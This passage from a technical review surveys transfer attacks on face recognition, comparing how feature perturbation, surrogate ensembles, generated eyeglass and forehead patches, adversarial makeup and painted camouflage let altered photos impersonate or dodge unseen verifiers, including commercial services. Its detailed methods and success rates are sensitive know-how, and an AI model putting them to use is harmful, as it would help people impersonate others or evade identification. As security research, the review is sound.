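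Their method is called BPFA (beneficial perturbation feature augmentation). As the attack traces the gradient back to the pixels, it also passes through the network's intermediate outputs, or feature maps. BPFA stores the gradient at each chosen feature map $\omega$ and, at the next step, pushes the new feature map the wrong way for the attacker:

$$\omega_t\;\leftarrow\;\omega_t+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{\omega}\mathcal{L}_{t-1}\bigr)$$

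$\mathcal L$ is the quantity the attacker wants to reduce, and $\eta$ is the size of the push. Changes to the image then have to reduce $\mathcal L$ despite the push. BPFA discards each push after one use, so two optimisers don't work against each other over many steps. It also reuses the gradient from the previous step, which saves a second backward pass, and it uses about 1% more memory or less.

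For impersonation, BPFA raised the plain attack's average rate on LFW from 21.5% to 33.3% over the twelve pairings. It added less to stronger attacks, raising dropout alone from 29.8% to 35.8% and dropout with momentum and diverse inputs from 52.2% to 54.8%. This suggests that the methods remove many of the same quirks.

For momentum with BPFA computed on MobileFace, the paper reports identical results for LFW and CelebA-HQ (36.5%, 94.0% and 15.1% on the three unseen models). One set is probably a copying error, so these results need checking. The averages above don't include this attack.

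Some of BPFA's benefit may come from changing the network at every step, regardless of the direction of the push. When Zhou, Ling and colleagues reversed the push so that it helped the attacker, transfer still improved in some cases, though by much less.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues also tested BPFA on dodging, using FaceNet as the surrogate and photographs from LFW. The table shows the percentage results for dropout, momentum and diverse inputs, first without BPFA and then with it.

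| Goal | FAR | MobileFace | IRSE50 | IR152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 0.001 | 30.7 → 31.8 | 47.9 → 52.5 | 34.5 → 38.5 |
| Dodging | 0.01 | 45.8 → 51.6 | 29.2 → 40.1 | 41.6 → 57.1 |

Dodging gained more than impersonation on every model, with increases of 6 to 16 points compared with 1 to 5. It also gained more as a share of the remaining failures. The geometric argument predicts the opposite, and Khedr and colleagues found the opposite when they switched to a better surrogate.

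The discrepancy might come from the different thresholds for dodging and impersonation. Better similarity scores produce new successes only for images that had narrowly missed the threshold. If many dodging images had scores just above theirs, a small improvement would have produced a large gain. Results from a single surrogate are not enough to confirm or rule out this explanation.

Dodging usually succeeds more often than impersonation, but the same table shows an exception on IRSE50. Impersonation succeeded there 47.9% of the time and dodging 29.2%, and impersonation stayed ahead after BPFA. The test used the harder threshold for each goal, and it made dodging harder still by comparing the altered image with the photograph it was made from. Dodging was tested the same way on MobileFace and IR152, yet it succeeded more often than impersonation on both. The choice of unseen verifier can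 evidently reverse the usual order when the test makes dodging especially hard.

### A surrogate that also learned another task

*Sibling-Attack* adds variety to the surrogate with a related task, facial attribute recognition. An attribute network processes the same faces for a different purpose, and its gradients may include shared features that a second face recogniser would miss. The surrogate is a single 152-layer network whose lower layers serve both tasks before it splits into an identity branch and an attribute branch. On each branch, the attack optimises the altered photograph to make its features resemble those of the chosen identity's photograph.

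The two branches often call for different changes to the pixels, so the attack alternates between them. It takes four small steps on one branch and saves the image after each. It then computes the other branch's gradient for all four saved images and combines them into one step, giving most of the weight to the latest. The earlier gradients keep the image from swinging back and forth between the two tasks. (The published formulas also contain weights for balancing the branches, but these sit inside the sign function, where a positive factor has no effect.)

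The researchers first checked which task pairs best with identity. The table gives the impersonation rates, in per cent, on the two unseen residual networks, IR50 and ResNet-101.

| Partner task | CelebA-HQ | LFW |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition (FaceNet) | 73.4 / 76.0 | 75.8 / 78.2 |
| Locating facial landmarks | 75.2 / 78.1 | 52.0 / 78.6 |
| Dividing the face into regions | 66.5 / 85.1 | 71.8 / 83.4 |
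| Recognising attributes | 93.0 / 93.4 | 97.6 / 96.8 |

The attribute branch scores much higher than face recognition in this table, but the face recognition figures match those for IR152 paired with FaceNet, which barely helped in the ensemble test. When IR152 was paired with IRSE50 instead, the two face recognisers reached 92.0% and 90.8% on CelebA-HQ, almost as high as the attribute branch. On LFW they reached 89.3% and 89.7%, which leaves the attribute branch a clear advantage, but less than half the one shown in the table.

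Sharing the lower layers mattered more than the attribute task, at least on IR50. On LFW, an attack that averaged the losses of two separate networks, one for identity and one for attributes, reached 80.9% on IR50 and 92.2% on ResNet-101. Sharing the layers raised these to 97.6% and 96.8%. Alternating between branches and using the earlier gradients added less than two points on either network, though there was little room left for improvement.

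Those two refinements helped more against commercial services. On LFW pairs, they raised the success rate of the attack with shared layers from 77.4% to 96.1% against Face++ and from 45.4% to 59.3% against Microsoft's service. The best rival attack, computed on IR152 and IRSE50, reached 64.3% and 45.6%.

All these attacks had a budget of 40, so their rates don't show how *Sibling-Attack* compares with DFANet or BPFA at a budget of 10. Both open targets were residual networks, like the surrogate. The experiments covered only impersonation, so they don't show whether an attribute branch would help dodging more or less than impersonation.

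### Many snapshots of one model

The most recent of these methods, Diverse Parameters Augmentation, returns to using an ensemble but builds it from a single public model. In the version of their paper presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2025, Zhou, Yin and colleagues train that model further and save copies along the way to use as the ensemble's members.

People who publish face models usually release the network that computes embeddings but not the output layer used in training, so an attacker can't simply resume the original training. Zhou, Yin and colleagues therefore attach a new output layer with random values and train on BUPT-Balancedface, another public face dataset. In a separate run, they train the same architecture from scratch. They save snapshots at regular intervals from both runs. Their chosen training length of 35 epochs (passes through the training data) gives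 17 networks, including the original.

The attack then averages the loss over all the snapshots. It also transforms the image at random and applies BPFA's push to every snapshot.

The impersonation tests on LFW used a budget of 10, a FAR of 0.001 and 200 steps. With MobileFace as the surrogate, DFANet achieved 7.0% on IR152 and 11.9% on FaceNet, BPFA achieved 15.8% and 17.8%, and the new method achieved 67.7% and 90.8%.

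That comparison favours Diverse Parameters Augmentation, which includes both BPFA and random transformations, while the other methods were run separately. A fairer comparison is with the strongest combination in the 2022 paper, which joined dropout, momentum, diverse inputs and BPFA. Those tests used the same four models, dataset, budget and FAR. Each cell below gives two percentages, the first for that combination and the second for Diverse Parameters Augmentation.

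| Surrogate | FaceNet | MobileFace | IRSE50 | IR152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | – | 31.8 / 56.9 | 52.5 / 65.0 | 38.5 / 42.6 |
| MobileFace | 45.4 / 90.8 | – | 99.0 / 98.2 | 27.1 / 67.7 |
| IRSE50 | 59.3 / 89.8 | 99.1 / 98.3 | – | 71.5 / 74.4 |
| IR152 | 39.6 / 90.3 | 29.6 / 96.4 | 64.2 / 99.4 | – |

The average success rate rises from 55% to 81%. For transfer from IRSE50 to FaceNet, it rises from about 26% with dropout alone to nearly 90%. So if the attacker is willing to train new networks, less similar models protect against impersonation much less than the DFANet results suggested.

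FaceNet remains the weakest surrogate, with success rates between 43% and 65% on the other three models. Its images did better against six models from a public toolbox, succeeding 77% to 89% of the time. The same surrogate and attack can therefore look mediocre or very strong depending on which unseen models the researchers choose.

The snapshots and BPFA's push both raised the attack's success rate. With MobileFace as the surrogate, the rate on FaceNet rose from 7.5% for the plain attack to 67.9% with the snapshots and 90.8% with both. On IR152, it rose from 5.3% to 35.9% and then 67.7%. In the earlier paper, BPFA added only a few percentage points to the strongest attack, so it seems to work much better on a varied set of networks than on a single one.

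It is less certain that the variety comes from the intermediate snapshots. To check, Zhou, Yin and colleagues used only the original model and the final network from each training run, and the rate on FaceNet fell from 67.9% to 33.6%. But this also reduced the number of networks from 17 to three, which could explain some or all of the drop. Training on BUPT-Balancedface also gave the attacker new data, and Zhong and Deng's tests show how much a surrogate's training data can matter. Testing an ensemble of 17 networks, each fully trained on that dataset from different random starting values, would help separate these explanations.

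The extra transfer requires the attacker to train a face recognition network twice and then compute 17 gradients at each step. Over 200 steps, that is 3,400 gradients per image, compared with 1,500 for DFANet and about 13 for the plain attack. Zhou, Yin and colleagues measured only impersonation, so it's unknown whether the method would improve dodging as much.

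## Generated makeup, patches and edited faces

The attacks described so far can change each colour value by any amount within the budget, and the results usually look like faint noise. A generative model is a network that has learned from many photographs to produce new images of the same kind. An attacker who can alter a picture only through such a network has to search among faces or makeup styles instead of all possible patterns.

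The argument for keeping adversarial faces realistic assumes that realistic face images occupy a thin surface, called the face manifold, within the space of all images. Linear maps between face models work well for ordinary photographs but apparently fail for adversarial ones. If different models produce similar results only for images on the manifold, an alteration that stays on it should affect an unseen verifier much as it affects the surrogate. For example, every face model has to respond to the shape of an eyebrow, while a particular pattern of noise may affect only the surrogate.

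These methods may instead transfer well because they make larger changes to the image. Most have no perturbation budget, so they can replace the area around the eyes or redraw the whole face, changing many pixels by far more than 10 or 16 units. In the extreme case, a generator could turn the source person into the chosen identity, and the result would transfer perfectly because any accurate verifier should accept it.

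To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would compare a face generator with a pixel attack, using the same surrogates, photographs and thresholds and the same measured amount of change to the image. A generator trained on something other than faces would show whether the face content matters. Changes of the same size made without any attack would show how much of the effect comes from covering or redrawing the face. Each experiment below includes only some of these comparisons.

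### Patches drawn by a face generator

Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, tested the idea for both goals with patches in the shape of eyeglass frames. Their generator, StyleGAN2, turns a list of numbers called a latent code into a realistic face. For impersonation, the attacker solves

$$\min_{s}\;D(x',x^r)\quad\text{where}\quad x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot h(s)$$

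Here $h(s)$ is the face generated from the code $s$, and the mask $M$ is one inside the frame area and zero elsewhere. Dodging maximises the same distance. At each step, the attack pastes the frame-shaped part of the generated face onto the source photograph, computes the distance with the surrogate model, and backpropagates the gradient through the generator to adjust the code.

Xiao and colleagues used a generator because ordinary pixel patches overfitted the surrogate model. Pixel patches transferred better when the search began from the target person's photograph instead of the source person's, which suggests that the usual search gets stuck on poor solutions. Transfer also rose as they allowed larger changes, peaked at a budget of about 40, and then fell. An unrestricted pixel patch therefore transferred worse than a restricted one, which is evidence that the size of the allowed change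 doesn't fully explain transfer.

The table shows their results, in per cent, on 400 LFW pairs for each goal. The first figure in each cell is for a pixel patch with a budget of 40, computed with momentum and random transformations, and the second is for the generated patch. The last column gives the impersonation rate when they simply copied the frame area from the chosen person's photograph.

| Surrogate | Unseen verifier | Dodging | Impersonation | Copied area |
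|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | FaceNet | 52.0 / 87.3 | 20.3 / 40.0 | 18.3 |
| CosFace | FaceNet | 35.5 / 92.8 | 27.0 / 46.0 | 18.3 |
| ArcFace | CosFace | 25.0 / 48.5 | 31.3 / 50.0 | 31.0 |
| FaceNet | CosFace | 10.3 / 24.5 | 19.3 / 24.3 | 31.0 |
| CosFace | ArcFace | 1.0 / 36.5 | 27.3 / 53.5 | 41.5 |
| FaceNet | ArcFace | 0.3 / 19.5 | 9.3 / 24.5 | 41.5 |

On average, the generator raised dodging from 20.7% to 51.5% and impersonation from 22.4% to 39.7%. Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that generated patches do much better than copying the chosen person's eye area holds with ArcFace or CosFace as the surrogate. With FaceNet, copying worked better than any computed patch.

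In their most useful control, they repeated the impersonation attack on LFW using a StyleGAN2 trained on photographs of cars instead of faces, with ArcFace as the surrogate. The car patches fooled ArcFace 98.3% of the time but CosFace only 6.3% and FaceNet 8.0%, compared with 50.0% and 40.0% for the generator trained on faces. Both generators had the same design, filled the same area and could use any colour. The car patches also changed the image substantially, so the size of the change can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence for the face-manifold explanation, though it covers only one surrogate and only impersonation.

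Training the generator on faces was not enough by itself, because it also has to be flexible enough to produce a face that fools the surrogate. ProGAN, an older face generator, reached 64.8% on ArcFace and about 15% on the two unseen models.

### A case where impersonation transferred better

The same table is a rare exception to the usual pattern of dodging transferring better than impersonation. With pixel patches, impersonation had a higher transfer rate than dodging in all four pairings where the unseen verifier was ArcFace or CosFace, but a lower rate in both pairings where the unseen verifier was FaceNet. From CosFace to ArcFace on LFW, for example, impersonation succeeded 27.3% of the time and dodging 1.0%. The same pattern held on CelebA-HQ.

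Thresholds probably explain much of this, because a stricter threshold makes dodging easier. Xiao and colleagues set theirs by the same rule as the RobFR benchmark, where FaceNet's threshold (0.42) was much stricter than ArcFace's (0.28) or CosFace's (0.25).

The generator weakened the pattern because it helped dodging more than impersonation. On LFW, generated patches still impersonated about as often as they dodged, or more often, on ArcFace and CosFace. On CelebA-HQ, dodging succeeded more often in five of the six pairings. This is probably partly because a generated patch covers the source person's eyes with someone else's, which removes evidence of the source person even if the surrogate guides the attack poorly.

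### A forehead patch with no face in it

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a patch that looks nothing like a face. GaP (Gaussian Patch) builds a grey forehead pattern from blurred spots. It tries a batch of random spots, keeps the one that most lowers the similarity score from an ArcFace surrogate, and repeats. This takes thousands of scores but no gradients. The paper tests dodging but not impersonation.

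They also tested two simpler patches of the kind that other studies of masks and glasses leave out. One was a plain grey rectangle, and the other was a piece of forehead from an unrelated person. The dodging rates on LFW, in per cent, were:

| Patch | ArcFace (surrogate) | FaceNet (unseen) | SphereFace (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangle | 2.3 | 15.9 | 29.4 |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7 | 68.2 | 58.1 |
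| GaP | 80.7 | 86.4 | 98.9 |

GaP succeeded on 86.4% of pairs against FaceNet, but a stranger's forehead, with no computation, succeeded on 68.2%. If GaP also succeeded on every pair where the forehead worked, it succeeded on about 57% of the pairs where the forehead failed. The same calculation gives 97% for SphereFace, so the computed pattern contributed more there.

The forehead taken from another person's face was four times as effective on FaceNet as the grey rectangle, though it covered no more skin. This supports the face-manifold explanation. These models seem to treat a blank area as missing information and a stranger's skin as evidence of a different person. But GaP doesn't look like a face and was more effective than both, so an attack doesn't have to look realistic to transfer.

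Restricting the search may itself make attacks more effective. When Kaznacheev and colleagues allowed colour, the dodging rate fell by about 11 points on ArcFace, the surrogate, and by 28 points on FaceNet, from 86.4% to 58.2%. A wider choice of patterns should allow at least as high a rate on the surrogate, so the drop on ArcFace suggests that the random search handled the extra options badly. The larger drop on FaceNet is consistent with colour also giving the search more ways to exploit ArcFace's quirks.

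### Makeup and the two goals

Makeup restricts attacks in another way, and two methods set the pattern for later work. Adv-Makeup (Yin et al., 2021) generates makeup that makes the wearer match a chosen identity. AMT-GAN (Hu et al., 2022) copies a makeup style from a reference photograph while shifting the face's embedding towards the chosen identity.

*Phantom* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting photographs from face swapping, collects published impersonation rates for these methods on CelebA-HQ, averaged over four unseen models with thresholds at a nominal FAR of 0.01. Adv-Makeup reached 12.5% and AMT-GAN 44.9%, compared with 29.8% for the ordinary momentum attack and 6.2% for unaltered photographs. Adv-Makeup's restriction to makeup did not guarantee good transfer.

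Kim and colleagues observe that most makeup methods aim at impersonation. Adv-Makeup and AMT-GAN do, as does DiffAM, a later method that uses a diffusion model (a generator that builds an image by removing noise step by step). Exceptions include CLIP2Protect (2023), which supports both impersonation and dodging and lets the user describe the makeup in words, and a 2021 dodging attack by Guetta and colleagues that uses natural-looking makeup.

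Kim and colleagues also measured dodging with several of these methods. They ran a search with each altered photograph and counted how often the top result was not another photograph of the source person. AMT-GAN and DiffAM kept their impersonation objectives, so their dodging was a side effect.

The table gives averages over the same four models. The last column estimates the typical change per colour value, on the scale of 0 to 255, from the reported peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of how far two images differ:

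$$\text{typical change}\approx\frac{255}{10^{\mathrm{PSNR}/20}}$$

| Method | Type | Impersonation (%) | Dodging in a search (%) | Typical change (impersonation / dodging) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 6.2 | 11.4 | 0 |
| TIP-IM | noise | 53.2 | 78.5 | 7 / 7 |
| AMT-GAN | makeup | 44.9 | 75.0 | 27 / 27 |
| CLIP2Protect | makeup | 61.6 | 86.0 | 27 / 36 |
| DiffAM | makeup | 75.8 | 68.0 | 24 / 24 |
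| *Phantom* | noise on the face | 76.0 | 95.0 | 4 / 5 |

The two rates come from different tests, so the table doesn't show that dodging transfers better. In a search, the source person loses first place if even one stranger scores higher, though a verifier might still accept the match. The order of the methods is more informative. DiffAM was the best of the three makeup methods at impersonation but the worst at dodging, behind AMT-GAN, which would be explained by double matches, where an image matches both the source and the target.

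The last column supports the size explanation. *Phantom* adds noise to the face area and limits each change to 16 units. It matched DiffAM's impersonation rate with roughly a sixth of DiffAM's typical change, and it did better than AMT-GAN at dodging with about a fifth of AMT-GAN's. *Phantom* does use a generator to choose the direction of a dodge, by producing a slightly different version of the source person's face. But when Kim and colleagues replaced that face with one fixed target for everybody, the dodging rate only fell from 95.0% to 94.7%, so the generator contributed almost nothing.

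These comparisons come from *Phantom*, which introduced one of the methods and copied the other methods' impersonation rates from earlier papers. PSNR also penalizes makeup heavily because it counts ordinary lipstick as damage. Makeup may still be preferable when a person will look at the photograph, but the figures give little reason to think it transfers better than noise of the same size.

*Phantom* also needed a slightly smaller change for impersonation than for dodging, which agrees with RobFR's white-box results. Kim and colleagues suggest that adding cues of a chosen identity takes less alteration than suppressing those of the source person.

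### Editing the whole face

In *Transferable Adversarial Face Attack with Text Controlled Attribute*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let the attacker describe an edit in words, such as "a female face with red lipstick". Their method, TCA², first finds the latent code from which StyleGAN2 can redraw the source photograph. A second network combines this code with the text and information about the chosen identity to produce a new code. This network is trained to make the new face match the chosen identity, fit the description and otherwise resemble the original. Training also rotates which of three surrogate models is treated as unseen, so that the edit doesn't depend on just one of them.

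The tests of TCA² covered only impersonation. On 1,000 celebrity photographs, TCA² had an average success rate of 61.9% across four unseen models at a FAR of 0.01, compared with 51.0% for the momentum attack and 60.3% for Adv-Diffusion, an earlier attack that uses a diffusion model. Redrawing the photographs with StyleGAN2 without an attack gave 5.1%, the same as leaving them unchanged. So redrawing alone does not make a face more likely to match the chosen identity. It might still make the source person harder to recognise, which an impersonation test doesn't measure.

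All these rates may overstate how often the attacks would fool a truly unseen verifier. Li and colleagues fine-tuned all four face models on the two photograph collections they then used for testing, so the surrogates and the unseen verifier had learned from the same pictures. In their tests, Adv-Makeup fooled FaceNet 32.0% of the time and the momentum attack 34.9%. Kim and colleagues collected corresponding rates of 1.4% and 2.6%. Shared training data is an obvious possible cause of the gap, though other differences between the experiments could contribute.

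*Adv-TGD* uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator that works from text. For each pair of people, the attack trains a small add-on to the generator and leaves the rest unchanged. Each of its 65 rounds goes as follows:

1. It compresses the source photograph into the generator's internal representation and adds a fixed amount of noise.
2. The generator, with the add-on, removes the noise.
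3. The attack keeps the new version inside a mask over the face and the original elsewhere, then converts the result back into an image.
4. It compares this image with the chosen identity on three surrogates and adjusts the add-on.

The main identity term, unlike the plain distance objectives, includes each surrogate's threshold:

$$L_{\text{identity}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(\tau_k+\Delta-s_k,\;0\bigr)$$

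where $s_k$ is the altered image's similarity to the chosen identity on surrogate $k$, $\tau_k$ is that surrogate's threshold and $\Delta$ is a safety margin. Once the image is comfortably over the threshold on a surrogate, that surrogate stops contributing. Another term penalises similarity to the source person.

*Adv-TGD* also tests only impersonation. On CelebA-HQ, with thresholds at a FAR of 0.01, the attack succeeded 94.8% of the time on IRSE50, 90.6% on IR152, 96.2% on MobileFace and 63.4% on FaceNet. The average of 86.3% is about ten points above *Phantom*'s 76.0% on the same four models, although the two tests used different photographs and target identities. Nearly all of that lead comes from IR152 and FaceNet. *Adv-TGD* typically changed each colour value by about 10 units, compared with about 4 for *Phantom*, so these results still don't separate the two explanations.

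The paper's controls suggest that the size of the image changes isn't the main cause of the attack's success. Letting the generator edit the whole image raised the typical change from about 10 to 17 units, but impersonation on IR152 fell slightly, from 91.0% to 88.5%. An older version of Stable Diffusion changed the images about three times as much and reached 87.5%. The extra change was apparently in places or forms that didn't help the attack.

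Removing the source-suppression term also hurt impersonation, lowering the success rate on IR152 from 91.0% to 84.6%. Dodging and impersonation competed under Zhou and Ling's budget of 10, but they seem to compete less when the attack can change the image more.

The researchers also found that most of the alteration consisted of broad changes, such as a different jawline, rather than fine noise. This fits the face-manifold explanation, but it also brings the attack closer to drawing a lookalike. PSNR and similar scores can't show how close it comes, because they compare pixels and don't measure whether a viewer would still recognise the source person.

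### A generator with the same budget as noise

One experiment does hold the budget equal. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, trained a network that takes a photograph and a chosen identity and outputs a pattern to add to the photograph. It keeps the pattern within the budget by setting

$$x'=x+\epsilon\tanh\bigl(G(x,c)\bigr)$$

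where $G$ is the generator and $c$ is the chosen identity. Since $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, no colour value changes by more than $\epsilon$. The "hierarchical" part of the title refers to dividing a long list of object classes among several generators, which matters little for faces because the tests used at most five chosen identities.

The researchers trained the generator against ArcFace and tested impersonation on LFW with a budget of 16. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, for five chosen identities.

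| Attack | FaceNet | CosFace | SphereFace | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 31.3 | 13.6 | 21.1 | 22.3 |
| Momentum with diverse inputs | 36.1 | 16.4 | 24.4 | 31.9 |
| Generator | 66.8 | 49.1 | 47.9 | 67.8 |

With the same limit on each colour value, the generator raised the average rate from 27.2% to 57.9%. With a single chosen identity, it reached 64.3%. So a generator can do better without a looser limit.

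That advantage may not come from the face manifold, since this generator never learned to draw faces. Yang, Dong and colleagues suggest that it learns a pattern characteristic of the target. They tested this on object classifiers by scaling the faint patterns to full contrast and feeding them, without the photographs, to three unseen classifiers. These assigned the intended class an average confidence of 0.35 to 0.46, compared with less than 0.01 for patterns from the momentum attack. They didn't report the equivalent test for face models.

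The generator also learns from many source photographs, whereas the momentum attack uses only one. Averaging over photographs may therefore help the generator, as averaging over models helped ensembles. A fair test would compare the generator with a pixel attack that learns one shared pattern from the same photographs.

The two rival attacks were also fairly weak. The pillow method of Byun and colleagues, which uses no trained generator, reached 84.2% when transferred from ArcFace to FaceNet with the same budget of 16. The model copies and thresholds may differ, but the result suggests that careful variation of the input can work as well as a generator.

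These experiments support a limited version of the face-manifold explanation. The car-generator experiment shows that face content matters when the attacker fills a patch, and the equal-budget test shows that a learned pattern can transfer better than noise computed for one image. For makeup and whole-face edits, nobody has compared attacks that change the image by the same amount, and *Phantom*'s results suggest that a good noise attack might close most of the gap.

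### After printing, painting and filming

All the rates so far are for altered image files. A physical version also has to work after printing or painting, in different poses and lighting, and through a camera.

Xiao and colleagues tested impersonation with one volunteer, who wore printed frames made to match three chosen identities. They report average similarity scores over 100 video frames for each identity, but no success rates. The generated patches averaged 0.27, 0.21 and 0.12 on CosFace, and 0.23, 0.25 and 0.33 on FaceNet. They scored higher than pixel patches in five of the six cases. If these were the same copies of the models as in RobFR, only one of the six averages would pass the threshold. The results therefore give limited support to their conclusion that the patches keep "high transferability" after printing.

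AT3D, a related method from 2023, works with the shape of the face as well as its colours. It alters the parameters of a standard 3D face model to produce a textured mesh that can be 3D-printed. *Adversarial Camouflage* describes this as another search in a small space of realistic faces, and credits it with better transfer and with getting past checks for fake faces, but notes that the need for special printing and a precise fit limits its use.

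Kaznacheev and colleagues filmed ten people wearing the GaP forehead patch, indoors and outdoors. The software compared each video frame with a database that included ten reference photographs of every participant. ArcFace, the surrogate, misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of frames, and the unseen FaceNet did so in 92% to 99%. The table has no figures for the same people without a patch, or with a patch showing someone else's forehead, so it's unclear how much of FaceNet's failure the computed pattern caused. Dodging is also easier in a database search like this one.

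*Adversarial Camouflage*, the largest of these physical tests, gave the least impressive results. It optimises simple painted stripes and chevrons, described by only a few numbers, and tests them for dodging. The researchers computed patterns on four face models and evaluated them on ten. They first simulated the paint on photographs of 32 people with an image generator, then painted three patterns on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs.

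On the six models that played no part in the optimisation, the best pattern dodged recognition about 76% of the time in simulation but only 17% on real faces. A random pattern dodged 4% of the time on real faces, so the optimisation still had an effect. It was concentrated in a few models:

| Unseen model | Simulated paint (%) | Real paint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (trained on VGGFace2) | 83.8 | 51.3 |
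| IResNet50 (trained on SFace) | 95.9 | 32.0 |
| SwinFace | 51.3 | 5.9 |
| EdgeFace | 55.8 | 5.6 |
| IResNet100 | 88.3 | 5.0 |
| IResNet18 | 83.2 | 2.8 |

The researchers say that the simulation generally preserved the order of patterns and models. It correctly ranked this pattern first, but it predicted the order of the models poorly. IResNet100 was one of the easiest models to dodge in simulation and one of the hardest in reality.

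Part of the drop may come from how they took the photographs. They photographed each volunteer on a single day in good, consistent light, so two unpainted pictures of the same person scored very high. They also chose each model's threshold from those pictures. The paint lowered the scores considerably, but many stayed just above the threshold. With older reference photographs or a stricter threshold, the same patterns would probably have dodged more often.

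## How the attacked system changes the transfer rate

The same attack can work well on one verifier and hardly at all on another. *Adv-TGD* reports that an older noise attack, used as a baseline on CelebA-HQ, achieved impersonation 60.5% of the time on IRSE50, 51.3% on a small mobile network, 34.1% on IR152 and 13.3% on FaceNet. Removing the clean successes with the formula given earlier lowers the mobile network's rate to about 44% and barely changes FaceNet's. Such systems differ in network design, image preparation, training and threshold.

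### Models of similar design

In the RobFR benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that attacks transfer best between models in the same architecture family. Light networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet were easy to fool with images made on other models, perhaps because many of them build on the same residual unit as larger networks. Images made on FaceNet transferred worst. FaceNet uses an Inception-ResNet architecture and was trained with a triplet loss, while most of the other models were trained with an angle-based loss.

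*Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (Li and Shao, 2025) gives exact transfer rates for eight models that also appear in RobFR. Li and Shao attacked each of the first four models in the table using each of the other three as a surrogate, and did the same within the last four. The rates are percentages for the momentum attack, averaged over the three surrogates. The second column repeats RobFR's white-box ratio, the size of the change needed to dodge divided by the size needed to impersonate.

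| Unseen verifier | White-box ratio | Dodging | Impersonation | Dodging's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.89 | 62.1 | 29.1 | 33 |
| SphereFace | 1.12 | 81.5 | 62.1 | 19 |
| CosFace | 1.20 | 78.8 | 61.4 | 17 |
| ArcFace | 1.23 | 58.3 | 40.4 | 18 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.23 | 83.2 | 68.1 | 15 |
| ResNet50 | 1.44 | 76.4 | 67.4 | 9 |
| MobileFace | 1.45 | 89.0 | 85.8 | 3 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 1.59 | 84.2 | 85.3 | −1 |

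Dodging's lead over impersonation shrinks almost steadily as the ratio rises. If Li and Shao used RobFR's copies and thresholds, much of the variation in this lead comes from how close each verifier's threshold is to the two kinds of pair. Impersonation transferred slightly better than dodging in three of the 24 pairings, all between light networks. From MobileFace to ShuffleNetV1, for example, impersonation succeeded 96.3% of the time and dodging 93.4%.

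The table also supports the claim that surrogates give better guidance for dodging than for impersonation, since dodging had a higher transfer rate on ResNet50 even though it needs a larger change there.

SphereFace and CosFace share a 20-layer network design. Images made on one dodged the other 92% to 96% of the time and succeeded at impersonation 74% to 81% of the time. Both rates were the highest for any pair among the first four models. FaceNet was the hardest of the eight models to impersonate someone on, but ArcFace was slightly harder than FaceNet to dodge.

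Network size alone is weak protection, although Yang and colleagues advise operators to choose larger networks. ResNet50 has over 30 times as many parameters as MobileFace and was trained with the same loss, but in their white-box tests, fooling it took only about 12% more change to the image, whether for dodging or impersonation.

### Knowing the design or the training photographs

*FACESEC* tested which kind of information helps an attacker more. The figures below are percentages, averaged over its five fixed-list systems, for the iterative attack on the whole image.

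| What the attacker knew | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75.6 | 15.8 |
| Training photographs | 78.8 | 21.8 |
| Network design | 91.4 | 58.2 |

Knowing the design helped far more than knowing the photographs. It added 42 points to impersonation but only 16 to dodging, which had less room to improve. It removed 65% of the remaining failures in dodging and 50% in impersonation, so by that measure it helped dodging slightly more.

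The one exception was ArcFace50, where dodging fell from 87% to 81% when the attacker knew the design. The comparison understates the benefit of knowing the design, because an attacker who didn't know it combined four other networks, while one who did used a single network.

In *FACESEC*, however, each fixed-list system was a public face model that had been trained further. If the surrogates were built the same way, a surrogate with the same design as its target also started from the same weights. An attacker who knew only the design of a privately trained network would lack that advantage.

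In tests on face verifiers, dodging images made on one FaceNet fooled another FaceNet, trained on a different photograph collection, 94% of the time. Among three ArcFace models that had the same training photographs but different depths, dodging images made on one model fooled another only about half the time. Attacks therefore don't always transfer well between models of the same family.

### Attention maps and landmark-guided cutout

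The heat maps that Yang and colleagues compared suggest one reason for poor transfer. If the surrogate relies mostly on the eyes, the attack mainly alters that region. An unseen verifier that relies more on the nose and mouth then loses little of the evidence it uses.

The proposed remedy, landmark-guided cutout, blacks out four small squares of the face at each step. Each square is 7 pixels wide, and together they cover less than 2% of a 112 × 112 image. Using more or larger squares eventually made transfer worse.

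Li and Shao measured a small benefit from landmark-guided cutout. Across the twelve pairings of FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace, it raised average dodging from 70.2% to 71.9% and impersonation from 48.3% to 49.6%. Random transformations of the whole image did better, at 74.7% and 52.1%.

Li and Shao accept the attention account but object to covering parts of the face, since a model's attention on an incomplete face may say little about its attention on a whole one. They noticed that a surrogate's attention drifts to other features as adversarial noise builds up. Their method uses that drift in two stages:

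1. It runs the momentum attack for $N$ steps. At each step it records the gradient of the score with respect to a middle layer's output, $h_k$, and adds these gradients together.
2. It starts again from the original photograph and changes the pixels so as to disrupt the features that had large gradients in the sum.

In the notation used here, the sum is

$$I=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{\partial D(x_k,x^r)}{\partial h_k}$$

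On the same twelve pairings, this method reached 75.9% for dodging and 53.0% for impersonation. It gained about five points for each goal, so differing attention might explain why attacks weaken on another model, but it doesn't seem to explain why impersonation weakens more. Even the first explanation is uncertain, because summing gradients from many noisy versions of an image also averages out the surrogate's quirks, as ensembles and dropout do, which could help whether or not attention is the cause.

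### When the system crops the face differently

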